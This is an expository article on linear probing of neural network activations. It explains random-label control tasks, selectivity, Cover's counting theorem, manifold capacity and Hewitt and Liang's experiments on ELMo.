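# Linear probes in high-dimensional activations: control tasks, selectivity and shattering dimensionality

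## Linear probes and three ways to assign random labels

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. For example, a probe might use a language model's activity as it processes a sentence to predict whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Neuroscientists train similar classifiers on brain recordings and usually call them decoders. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, regard linear probing as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of decoding brain scans.

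Linear probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but their accuracy is hard to interpret. A large network's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear classifier can separate the data into many different groupings, including meaningless ones. This problem matters more if networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, an idea known as superposition. One check is to train the probe on random labels and see how well it does. However, researchers have assigned random labels in several ways, and a probe that fails completely on one kind can succeed completely on another.

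### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. The vector of numbers that it computes at one layer is an activation; a language model computes one for each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, a layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. If we leave out some normalization steps, its value after layer ℓ is

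h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that token. Attn is the output of a layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

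Although the residual stream is a sum, this doesn't guarantee that linear tools suit transformers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that each layer's output depends nonlinearly on what the stream already contains, so a vector added at one layer has no simple, predictable effect on later layers. The use of linear methods therefore has to be justified by their results.

A linear probe with two possible answers takes an activation h with d numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the products together with a constant called the bias:

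s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_dh_d + b

The probe outputs "yes" if s is above zero and "no" otherwise, so the bias sets the threshold that the weighted sum must pass. For several classes, the probe computes one such score per class. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g typically turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and biases to reduce errors on a set of labelled activations, while the network stays frozen. The activations for which s is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a similar flat boundary in higher dimensions.

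Training accuracy is the share of right answers on the examples used to set the weights. In a wide network it carries very little information. Each training example gives the probe one equation to satisfy, say s = +1 for "yes" and s = −1 for "no", and the probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers. When there are fewer examples than adjustable numbers, the probe can ordinarily satisfy every equation at once, whatever the labels are. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of prospective representations in language models, for example, trained a probe on 2,625 examples in a space of 5,376 dimensions. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of right answers on examples kept out of training.

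### From accuracy to representation

The disputed inference is that if a probe predicts X from the activations, the network represents X. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. After some preprocessing, a linear classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on test data, using activations from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines the truth of a statement by its early to middle layers, even when it goes on to produce a false answer. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of references that language models invent, explicitly states the general rule that linear separability counts as evidence that the network represents a concept as a direction.

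Barez and colleagues allow a weaker conclusion, that the property is decodable. Later layers may never use it, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with it, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Random labels address a further doubt, about the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the activations preserve all the information in the input. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem.

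Researchers like linear probes partly because they are among the least expressive probes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, add a biological reason, which is that if a linear decoder can read a variable from a brain region, a single downstream neuron with enough connections could read it too. But how much the restriction to linear boundaries rules out depends on how the points are arranged.

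### Four points on a square

In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) define a dichotomy as a split of a set of points into two parts. A dichotomy is balanced if its parts are equal in size, and linearly separable if some hyperplane has one part on each side.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with four stimuli: a red circle, a red triangle, a blue circle and a blue triangle. Suppose their activations sit at the corners of a square, with circles at x = 0, triangles at x = 1, red shapes at y = 0 and blue shapes at y = 1. Four points have three balanced dichotomies, or ways to split them into two pairs. A vertical line through the middle of the square separates circles from triangles, and a horizontal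 line separates red from blue. The third dichotomy pairs the red circle with the blue triangle and the red triangle with the blue circle, so each pair occupies opposite corners. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two features, which is true when a stimulus is a triangle or blue, but not both.

No line can separate the XOR groups. The score of a linear probe on the square is s(x, y) = w_1x + w_2y + b, and therefore

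s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = s(1,0) + s(0,1)

To separate the groups, the probe would need positive scores on one pair of opposite corners and negative scores on the other. One pair's scores would then have a positive sum and the other's a negative sum, but the two sums are equal. A line can therefore classify at most three corners correctly.

Adding a neuron that responds only to blue triangles moves the four points out of a single plane, which lets a linear probe separate the XOR groups. If the neuron's activity z is 1 for the blue triangle and 0 for the other stimuli, the weighted sum x + y − 2z is 0 for the red circle and the blue triangle and 1 for the other two, so a threshold of one half separates the groups. A linear probe can now read out all three balanced dichotomies. A successful XOR probe therefore shows that the four points do not lie in a plane, but it does not show whether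 the network uses the category "red circle or blue triangle".

### Labels for examples, word types and conditions

An invented dataset shows how much it matters how random labels are assigned. A researcher records twelve activations of twenty numbers each from a language model, using sentences that contain "light" or "watch" as a noun or a verb. There are three sentences for each of the four combinations of word and part of speech. The researcher trains a linear probe on two sentences from each combination and holds out the third. Suppose that activations from the same combination lie close together, and that the four clusters are well separated and do not lie in one plane. The researcher then uses coin tosses to assign the labels A and B in three ways.

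| Word and use | A fresh label for every example (two training, one held out) | One label per word type | One label per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "light", noun | A, B; held out: B | A | A |
| "light", verb | B, B; held out: A | A | B |
| "watch", noun | A, A; held out: B | B | B |
| "watch", verb | B, A; held out: A | B | A |

With **example-level labels**, every activation gets its own coin toss. The probe has 21 adjustable parameters and eight training examples, so it can fit all eight, if necessary by using small accidental differences between two sentences from the same cluster. The labels of the four held-out sentences are independent of anything the probe learned, so it gets two of them right on average.

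The same happens on a large scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels of image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks on them. The networks reached zero training error but did no better than chance on the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this is because the training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so there is none for a model to learn.

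Example-level labels should therefore give chance accuracy for any network and any probe, however wide the activations. A score clearly above chance would point to a fault in the procedure, such as the same example appearing in both the training and the test set. Several recent probing studies include this check. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced average accuracy on a three-way task to 0.332. *To See or To Please* (2026) took 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models, labelled a random half 0 and the rest 1, and found mean held-out accuracies of 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478. Probes that separated intact images from noise reached 0.99 or more. The researchers wanted to answer the objection that any two distributions of inputs might be trivially separable in such models. Their test does not quite answer it, because random halves of a single distribution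 do not differ systematically, whereas two arbitrary kinds of input do.

**Type-level labels** are assigned once per word type. A word type is a word such as "light", and its tokens are the individual occurrences of that word in text. In the invented dataset, every token of "light" gets A and every token of "watch" gets B, whatever the sentence. The probe now scores four out of four on the held-out sentences, because both words were in its training data and the new tokens' activations lie near the old ones. A probe for the real distinction between nouns and verbs would also score four out of four, so we can't use held-out accuracy to distinguish the grammatical property from labels assigned by coin toss.

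Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign random labels by word type. For a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, they drew a tag at random for each word type, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and gave it to every token of that type. They explicitly distinguished this scheme from Zhang's, since randomizing by type leaves a strong but non-linguistic structure for the probe to find. To succeed, a probe has to identify the word behind each activation and recall its tag. It cannot do so for words that were absent from training, so the highest accuracy to expect is the fraction of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. The same ability can inflate the score on the real task, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that has memorized word identities will tag those words correctly without using any more general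 information in the activation.

**Condition-level labels** are assigned to the recurring situations, or conditions, of an experiment. A condition is usually a combination of task variables, here a word and its use, and has many examples or trials. The labels in the last column of the table happen to be the XOR of word and use. Because the four clusters do not lie in a plane, a hyperplane can separate the two groups, and the probe again scores four out of four on held-out sentences. If the clusters had formed a flat square, the probe could still have fitted the eight training sentences through their accidental differences, but it could not have generalized to new ones. Held-out accuracy on condition-level labels therefore depends on the geometry of the activations, while on example-level labels it is at chance whatever the geometry.

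Neuroscience experiments have few enough conditions that researchers can test every balanced dichotomy instead of assigning labels at random. Fascianelli and colleagues recorded from two monkeys in a task with eight conditions. These allow 35 balanced dichotomies, because there are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight and each split is counted twice. Four of the 35 correspond to the main variables of the task, such as the rule the animal had to follow. The average accuracy over all 35 equals the expected accuracy for a balanced labelling picked at random.

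With both type-level and condition-level labels, a probe can pass a held-out test because the same labelled words or conditions appear in the training and test sets. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect with photographs. The retina does not separate cats from dogs as categories, yet they would expect a linear decoder of retinal activity to tell the cats from the dogs in new recordings if the animal sees the same photographs as in training. Only a test on different cats and dogs would show that the decoder cannot distinguish the categories in general. The equivalent in the invented dataset would be to hold out every sentence with "watch", so the probe could only guess that word's label.

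The literature does not always distinguish these schemes. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels "to inputs", which fits all three. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) attributes its control task to Hewitt and Liang. The task gives each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer out of four. Unless the same question appears in both the training and test data, these labels are example-level, and subtracting the control accuracy from the real accuracy removes little more than the 25% expected from guessing.

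Language researchers treat success on recurring random labels as a warning, because a probe that can memorize arbitrary labels may also have scored well on the real task by memorizing. They therefore measure selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Neuroscientists treat such success as a sign of flexibility, because a brain area that supports many dichotomies could serve many different tasks through simple readouts. Their measure, shattering dimensionality, rises with the number of dichotomies that a linear decoder can read.

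## How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

A labelling assigns "yes" or "no" to every point, so N points have 2^N labellings. Each dichotomy accounts for two of them, because its groups can swap labels. A line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of the square's corners, all except XOR and its reverse. The separable labellings can also be counted exactly in higher dimensions, provided that the points avoid special alignments. Thomas Cover used this count in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) to study what a single artificial neuron can learn. Most later work cites the version he published in 1965, although the argument goes back to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

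### General position and Cover's count

Points in d dimensions are in general position if no two coincide, no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on, up to no d + 1 lying on a hyperplane. In two dimensions, only the first two conditions apply. According to Cover, points drawn independently at random are in general position with probability one exactly when a point has zero probability of landing on any given hyperplane.

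For N points in general position, a linear probe with a bias can separate

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

labellings. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Cover stated the count for hyperplanes through the origin. A bias adds one dimension to his formula, because it acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every point. The same number is an upper limit for any N points, whether or not they are in general position, as Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang note in *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016).

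The proof adds one point at a time, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version. Suppose we have a separable labelling of N points and add a new point p. If some separating hyperplane passes through p, shifting it slightly to one side or the other gives p either label, so the old labelling extends in two ways. If none does, all the separating hyperplanes have p on the same side, so the old labelling extends in only one way. If two of them had p on opposite sides, we could turn one gradually into the other while still separating the old points, and it would pass through p on the way.

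The total for N + 1 points is therefore L(N, d) plus the number of old labellings that a hyperplane through p can separate. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point costs it one degree of freedom, so it can separate as many labellings as an unrestricted hyperplane in one dimension fewer:

L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

A single point has two labellings. In zero dimensions only the bias remains, and it gives every point the same label, so there are again two labellings. Applying the recursion from these starting values gives the formula.

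A line can separate all eight labellings of the square's first three corners. Since L(3, 1) = 6, the fourth corner can take either label in six of these cases and only one label in the other two, which gives 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 labellings. In one of the two restricted cases, the red triangle and the blue circle are "yes" and the red circle is "no", so every separating line has the blue triangle on the "yes" side.

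The formula gives the number of separable labellings, but which ones are separable depends on how the points are arranged. If we move the fourth point inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can still separate 14 labellings. It can now separate all three balanced dichotomies, including XOR, but it can't separate the inner point from the other three. XOR fails on a flat square but not on this flat arrangement, so a successful XOR probe rules out a flat square but not every flat arrangement.

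### A probe in 4,096 dimensions

The share of separable labellings is L(N, d)/2^N. This equals the probability of at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes large cases easy to work out.

Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models. For 4,097 points or fewer, there are at most 4,096 tosses, so there cannot be more than 4,096 heads and every labelling is separable. For 8,194 points there are 8,193 tosses, and by symmetry the chance of at most 4,096 heads is exactly one half, so half of the labellings are separable. The share falls sharply around 8,194 points, from about 98.5% at 8,000 to about 1.2% at 8,400. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random points per adjustable weight. This limit applies to labelled points, and different bounds apply to the number of features that a network can store in overlapping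 directions.

Perfect training accuracy on up to 4,097 points in general position therefore provides no information about the network, since it is guaranteed even for activations from an untrained network or vectors from a random number generator. It is still nearly certain at 8,000 points.

If each of 20,000 activations were labelled by a separate coin toss, a linear probe could almost never fit all the labels. A perfect fit would therefore rule out only random labelling of individual examples, and the probe might still have memorized word identities.

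Cover also asked when a training set determines the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it on either side. A new point in general position with d or fewer training points is always ambiguous, because the set is separable whichever label the new point gets. In high dimensions, almost all new points remain ambiguous up to two training points per dimension. At three per dimension, about half are still ambiguous, according to Cover's formula.

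This calculation covers random labels. It deliberately leaves out that points of the same category may lie close together and that a training method may prefer a hyperplane midway between the groups, both of which help real classifiers. The probe in *Before the Choice* was trained on fewer examples than the activations had dimensions, which by Cover's criterion is too few to settle the label of any new activation. When such a probe does well on held-out data, its success must come from how the activations are arranged and how training chooses among the many hyperplanes that fit.

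### Eight conditions

Suppose a neuroscience experiment combines three yes/no variables, and each variable shifts the average activation by a fixed amount in its own direction. The average activations for the eight combinations then form the corners of a cube or a slanted version of one, which has the same separable labellings. Neuroscientists compare this factorized arrangement with recordings from monkeys.

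A cube is not in general position, because the four corners of each face lie in a plane. The entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the number of separable labellings as 14 for the square and 104 for the cube. Cover's formula gives the numbers for eight points in general position:

| Arrangement of the eight points | Separable labellings, out of 256 |
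|---|---|
| Corners of a cube | 104 |
| General position, 3 dimensions | 128 |
| General position, 4 dimensions | 198 |
| General position, 5 dimensions | 240 |
| General position, 6 dimensions | 254 |
| General position, 7 or more dimensions | 256 |

Only 7 of the cube's 35 balanced dichotomies are separable, and in each of them opposite corners have opposite labels. This is because the scores at two opposite corners always add up to twice the score at the cube's centre, so the sum is the same for all four pairs. If the sum is positive, each pair has at least one "yes" corner. A balanced labelling has four "yes" corners, so each pair must have exactly one. The same reasoning applies to "no" if the sum is negative. If the sum is zero, the two scores in each pair have opposite signs, so the labels again differ.

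If each of the four pairs of opposite corners contains one "yes", there are 16 possible labellings, or eight dichotomies. Three of these split the cube along an axis, one for each variable. Four are majority-type dichotomies, which separate a corner and its three neighbours from the other four corners. Each can be separated by a plane perpendicular to one of the cube's long diagonals. The eighth is three-way parity, which depends on whether the number of "yes" variables is odd. No plane can separate it, because it reduces to XOR on every face of the cube.

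Unbalanced groupings are easier to separate. A plane can separate any single corner of the cube from the rest, as well as 12 of the 28 pairs of corners and 24 of the 56 triples, but only 14 of the 70 groups of four. Adding the reversed labellings for the smaller groups and the two uniform labellings brings the total to 104. A rare property is therefore geometrically easier to probe for than one that divides the conditions equally.

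With thousands of neurons or activation dimensions, eight measured averages will almost always be in general position, if only because of small measurement errors. All 35 balanced dichotomies of the averages are then separable, just as they would be for eight random vectors. To learn anything about the geometry, researchers have to test whether the dichotomies remain separable when responses vary from trial to trial.

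### Activations that fill few directions

Activations can vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to capture a chosen share of the variation, often 80%. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to describe the activity.

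A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies any point on it, but a twisted ring can extend in many directions. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings from head-direction cells, which track where an animal is facing. The activity formed a ring whose embedding dimension was much larger than one.

Linear separability depends on the directions that the points span. If all the activations lie in a flat, 100-dimensional part of a 4,096-dimensional space, the other 3,996 dimensions do not help a probe, which can separate half of all labellings at 202 points instead of 8,194. Low intrinsic dimension alone does not impose this limit. The curve (t, t², …, t^d) is one-dimensional, but any distinct points on it are in general position in d dimensions, so Cover's full count applies to them.

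Real data often fall between these cases, with some points in general position and others aligned. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove bounds on the number of separable labellings for any finite set of points. Their upper bound is Cover's count for the dimension that the whole set spans. Their lower bound uses the largest number s such that every group of s points is linearly independent. For the cube, with a constant coordinate added for the bias, the dimension is four and s is three, so the upper bound is 128 and the lower bound is 58. The true count is 104. For data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, Häberle and Bölcskei find a capacity of twice the smallest dimension that any piece spans.

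Adding neurons does not necessarily increase the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate. Marzi, Hespanha and Madhow (2018), in *On the information in spike timing*, observe that a linear map into a larger space cannot produce general position. They simulated a network of spiking neurons that maps patterns nonlinearly into a larger space, assigned random labels to 100 patterns, and tested whether a linear classifier could separate the patterns by label. When each input neuron was connected to at least half of the larger network, the share of separable labellings was the same as for random vectors. When each was connected to only 20%, almost no labellings were separable, because too few neurons responded to the input.

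In practice, activations are not confined exactly to a few directions. If they vary widely along 100 directions and very slightly along 3,996 others, they are still in general position in 4,096 dimensions. A probe can fit arbitrary training labels by putting very large weights on the directions that hardly vary. The effective dimension, measured by variance, limits the probe only if it must tolerate some noise.

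### Margins and noisy conditions

The margin of a hyperplane that classifies every point correctly is its distance from the nearest point. Cover's count includes every labelling that a hyperplane can separate, however small the margin. If the neuron for blue triangles in the four-stimulus example has a response of 0.01 instead of 1, XOR is still separable, but its largest possible margin is about 0.0025, compared with about 0.5 for colour or shape. If that neuron's activity also fluctuates by about 0.05 from trial to trial, a probe that relies on it will barely beat chance at XOR on new trials, even though Cover's count for the four average activations is unchanged.

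Requiring a margin lowers the capacity. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2015) builds on a formula by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner for random points whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. With no margin, the formula gives Cover's two points per dimension. If every point has to lie at least half a standard deviation from the hyperplane, the capacity falls to about 0.96 points per dimension, and at one standard deviation it falls to about 0.52. In 4,096 dimensions, a margin of one standard deviation reduces the limit from 8,192 points to about 2,100.

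Chung and colleagues then replaced the points with manifolds, which are continuous sets of activations for the same object or condition. Photographs of one dog, for example, produce different activations as the light or viewing angle changes. The classifier has to put each manifold entirely on the correct side of the hyperplane. Manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension for which a linear classifier can typically do this when the labels are random.

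For line segments with random centres and directions, the capacity α depends on the length of the segments:

1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R

R is half the length of a segment divided by the typical distance of its centre from the origin. At R = 0 the segments are points, and the capacity is 2. At R = 1 it falls to 1, because the two ends of each segment behave like unrelated points, so there are twice as many points to classify. For infinitely long lines it is 2/3, because the hyperplane has to run parallel to every line, which leaves one fewer dimension per line for separating the centres. Simulations in 200 dimensions agreed closely with these predictions.

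Noise in more directions lowers the capacity further. For D-dimensional balls with R = 1, the capacity is 2/(D + 1), so a probe with 4,096 dimensions could separate only about 160 clouds that each extend in 50 directions. Smaller clouds can also lower the capacity substantially. When D is large, separating small balls is equivalent to separating their centres with an additional margin of R√D. Clouds with 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.1 therefore add a margin of 1, which lowers the capacity to about 0.52.

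These results imply that we should compare the width of the network with the number of examples when each example is labelled separately, but with the number of clouds when labels are type-level or condition-level, because all the examples in a cloud then share a label. At the embedding layer of a model that adds no position information there, every occurrence of a word has the same vector. A million tokens of 1,000 word types then form only 1,000 distinct points, and a wide enough probe could fit any labelling of the types. Collecting more tokens of the same words would not prevent this. In later layers, context spreads the tokens of a word into a cloud, so the size and shape of the clouds matter.

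Chung and colleagues assumed that the classifier has access to each entire manifold and did not calculate how many samples it needs to generalize. A probe trained on a few examples per condition may therefore do worse than the capacity suggests. Real clouds also differ in size and may be correlated, whereas the basic theory assumes equal balls in random positions.

### Separating one class from the rest

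Cover's count and manifold capacity average over many labellings, while a probing study usually concerns one. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure how close one particular class is to being separable. For a target class A and competing examples B, they consider every half-space (the region on one side of a hyperplane) that contains all of A, and find the smallest number m of competing examples that such a half-space must also contain. Their measure is

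s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|

where |A| is the number of target examples. It equals 1 when the classes are separable and otherwise never exceeds the best accuracy a linear classifier could reach on the same points. It also depends on which class is the target. When one point lies inside a triangle, any half-space containing the inner point must include at least one corner, so the score is 0 with the inner point as the target. With the three corners as the target, the inner point is the only intruder, and the score is 2/3.

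Wei and colleagues prove that the score stays the same under any linear map that loses no information, with or without a constant shift. Expanding an activation into a wider vector, as many networks do before applying a nonlinear function, therefore cannot by itself make a class more separable. The nonlinear function can make the class more or less separable. Wei and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a minimum improvement. In all 8,202 controlled tests that met the conditions for keeping earlier separations intact, the improvement was at least the guaranteed amount.

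They also examined a vision transformer trained on 100,000 images in 200 classes, testing whether a hyperplane could separate each class from all the others. In the trained model's first feed-forward module, their search found exact separations for seven classes before the nonlinear function and 177 immediately after it. By the third module, it found 177 both before and after the function. The search can miss a hyperplane that exists, so these numbers are lower bounds, and some of the difference in the first module may reflect how hard the hyperplanes were to find.

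In the untrained network, the same search found separations for about 65 classes after the first nonlinear function and for 101 to 111 in the deeper modules. Random weights were therefore enough to make about half of the classes exactly separable on the images tested. Each test also set 500 images against 99,500, the kind of unbalanced grouping that is easier to separate on the cube. Wei and colleagues did not run the same test on arbitrary groups of 500 images, so their results don't show how much of this separability depends on the classes being real.

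## Control tasks and selectivity in the original experiments

Language researchers knew that probes could do well on networks with random weights before anyone had proposed control tasks. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared what networks learn about grammar from different training tasks, such as translating sentences or predicting the next word. The networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector of activations after each word. The baseline was a probe on an untrained LSTM.

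Zhang and Bowman's probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a layer of 1,000 "hidden" units between the activation and the answer. It predicted the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles that linguists have annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags and the structure of each sentence. They also tried a lookup that gives every word its most common tag in the training data.

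| Labelled data used to train the probe | Word lookup | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one, but with only 1% of the data it fell 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup. Results were similar for a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe how each word can combine with others.

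Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing. An LSTM with random weights mixes the words it has processed into its activations without discarding much, so a probe with enough labelled examples could identify the neighbouring words and memorize which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on every trained LSTM did worse than probes on the untrained ones.

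The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring words. That accounts for the gap between trained and untrained networks, but it leaves open how much of the 97% a probe could achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (EMNLP 2019) designed control tasks to measure a probe's ability to memorize.

### Building the two control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model assigns each word one of two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. If the activations also encode the word's identity, a probe can learn from its labelled examples which words are R and which are S. Its high accuracy would then wrongly suggest that the model itself makes this distinction.

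A control task keeps the real task's inputs and possible answers but replaces the rule for choosing an answer with a random one for each word type. No network can have learned these random rules in advance, so only the probe can learn them.

For part-of-speech tagging, the control task assigns each word type v a random tag C(v), so a sentence x_1, …, x_T has the labels C(x_1), …, C(x_T). Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution of the random tags is not crucial.

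Their second task was dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root points to the word it depends on, called its head. For example, an article points to its noun and a subject to its verb. The probe has to pick the head from all the words in the sentence. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not exist in all of them. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word type one of three rules with equal probability: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

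An invented example shows one possible result of both procedures:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | singular noun | preposition | chased | last word | cat |
| the | determiner | plural noun | dog | first word | yesterday |
| dog | singular noun | adjective | chased | last word | cat |
| chased | past-tense verb | singular noun | none (root) | first word | not scored |
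| the | determiner | plural noun | cat | first word | yesterday |
| cat | singular noun | past-tense verb | chased | itself | cat |

The two occurrences of "the" have different real heads but the same control head. To solve the control task, a probe has to recognize the word and find the beginning or end of the sentence, but it does not need grammar. Each word has one of only three possible rules, compared with 45 possible tags in the other control task, so a random guess at the rule is right a third of the time. Control accuracies for the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

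Unseen word types set a ceiling on control accuracy. If p is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, then

ceiling = p + (1 − p) × c

For example, the ceiling is about 97.5% when p = 0.97 and c = 0.15. The real task has no such ceiling, because a probe can use the spelling or context of a new word.

Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, can be negative. A word like "light" can have different real tags in different contexts but always has the same control tag, so a probe given only the word itself may do better on the control task.

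The procedure requires labels that belong to single words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) reused it for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. They point out that it does not apply to sentence-level tasks such as classifying news by topic, and that it is unclear how to extend it to names that span several words.

### ELMo and the probes

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model trained to predict both the next and the previous word (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018, *Deep contextualized word representations*). ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its characters, without using context. Two layers of LSTMs then add context from both directions. Each direction contributes 512 numbers, so each layer has 1,024 dimensions. Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on the first LSTM layer, which they call ELMo1.

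They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank and reported accuracy on its separate development set of 1,700 sentences. Voita and Titov (2020) later used the same data in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* and counted 950,028 word tokens in the training set and 40,117 in the development set.

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang compared three probes:

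- The **linear** probe computes one weighted sum per tag, which takes about 46,000 weights.
- **MLP-1** has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activation and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The probe has about 1.07 million weights.
- **MLP-2** has two such layers and about 2.07 million weights.

Dependency edges involve pairs of words, so a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. It scores word j as the possible head of word i by

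s(i, j) = h_jᵀ A h_i + b

This multiplies every number in one word's activation by every number in the other's, then takes a weighted sum of the products. The weight matrix A has about a million entries. For this task, the MLPs receive the activations of both words side by side.

### Similar accuracy, different capacity to memorize

With the default settings, the probes had the following accuracies and selectivities, in percentage points:

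| Task and probe | Selectivity | Real accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 26.0 | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 4.5 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| Part of speech, MLP-2 | 4.2 | 97.3 | 93.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 6.6 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | −0.7 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-2 | 1.9 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

MLP-1 was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on part of speech, a difference of about 40 of the 40,117 words, and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the MLP's greater expressive power, so it would not be evidence that ELMo encodes some parts of speech nonlinearly.

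For dependency edges, the paper's main text gives selectivities of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for MLP-2. In the paper's results table, those values are for probes trained with dropout, a regularization method, and the defaults are 6.6 and 1.9. The correction matters most for the bilinear probe, whose lead over MLP-1 shrinks from 17.4 points to 7.3. The default bilinear probe, though fairly simple, could learn most of the random rules.

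Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten MLP-1 probes on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the annotators had marked "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better at recognizing singular proper nouns, whereas the MLPs often labelled words such as "Systems" and "Operations" in company names as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined the two. If so, the mistakes came from the way the probes combined these features, and would be a poor guide to how ELMo represents the words.

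In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, assigning each word its most common tag gave 89.9% accuracy on the same corpus. A probe that scores 97% must be using something more, such as the word's spelling, its neighbours or grammatical information in the activation. The control task measures how well a probe of this kind can memorize word types when the task requires it, but a separate probe trained on the real task may memorize much less. A selectivity of 26 therefore does not mean that 26 points of the linear probe's accuracy came from grammar.

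### Why the linear probe memorized only part of the vocabulary

The training sentences contain roughly 44,000 word types, about 43 for every dimension of ELMo1. By Cover's theorem, the limit for linearly separating points with random two-way labels is about two points per dimension, or 2,050 points here. The control task has 45 tags, but we can apply the limit to one pair of tags at a time. If the linear probe labelled every type correctly, the difference between the scores for any two tags would define a hyperplane that separates the types with one tag from those with the other.

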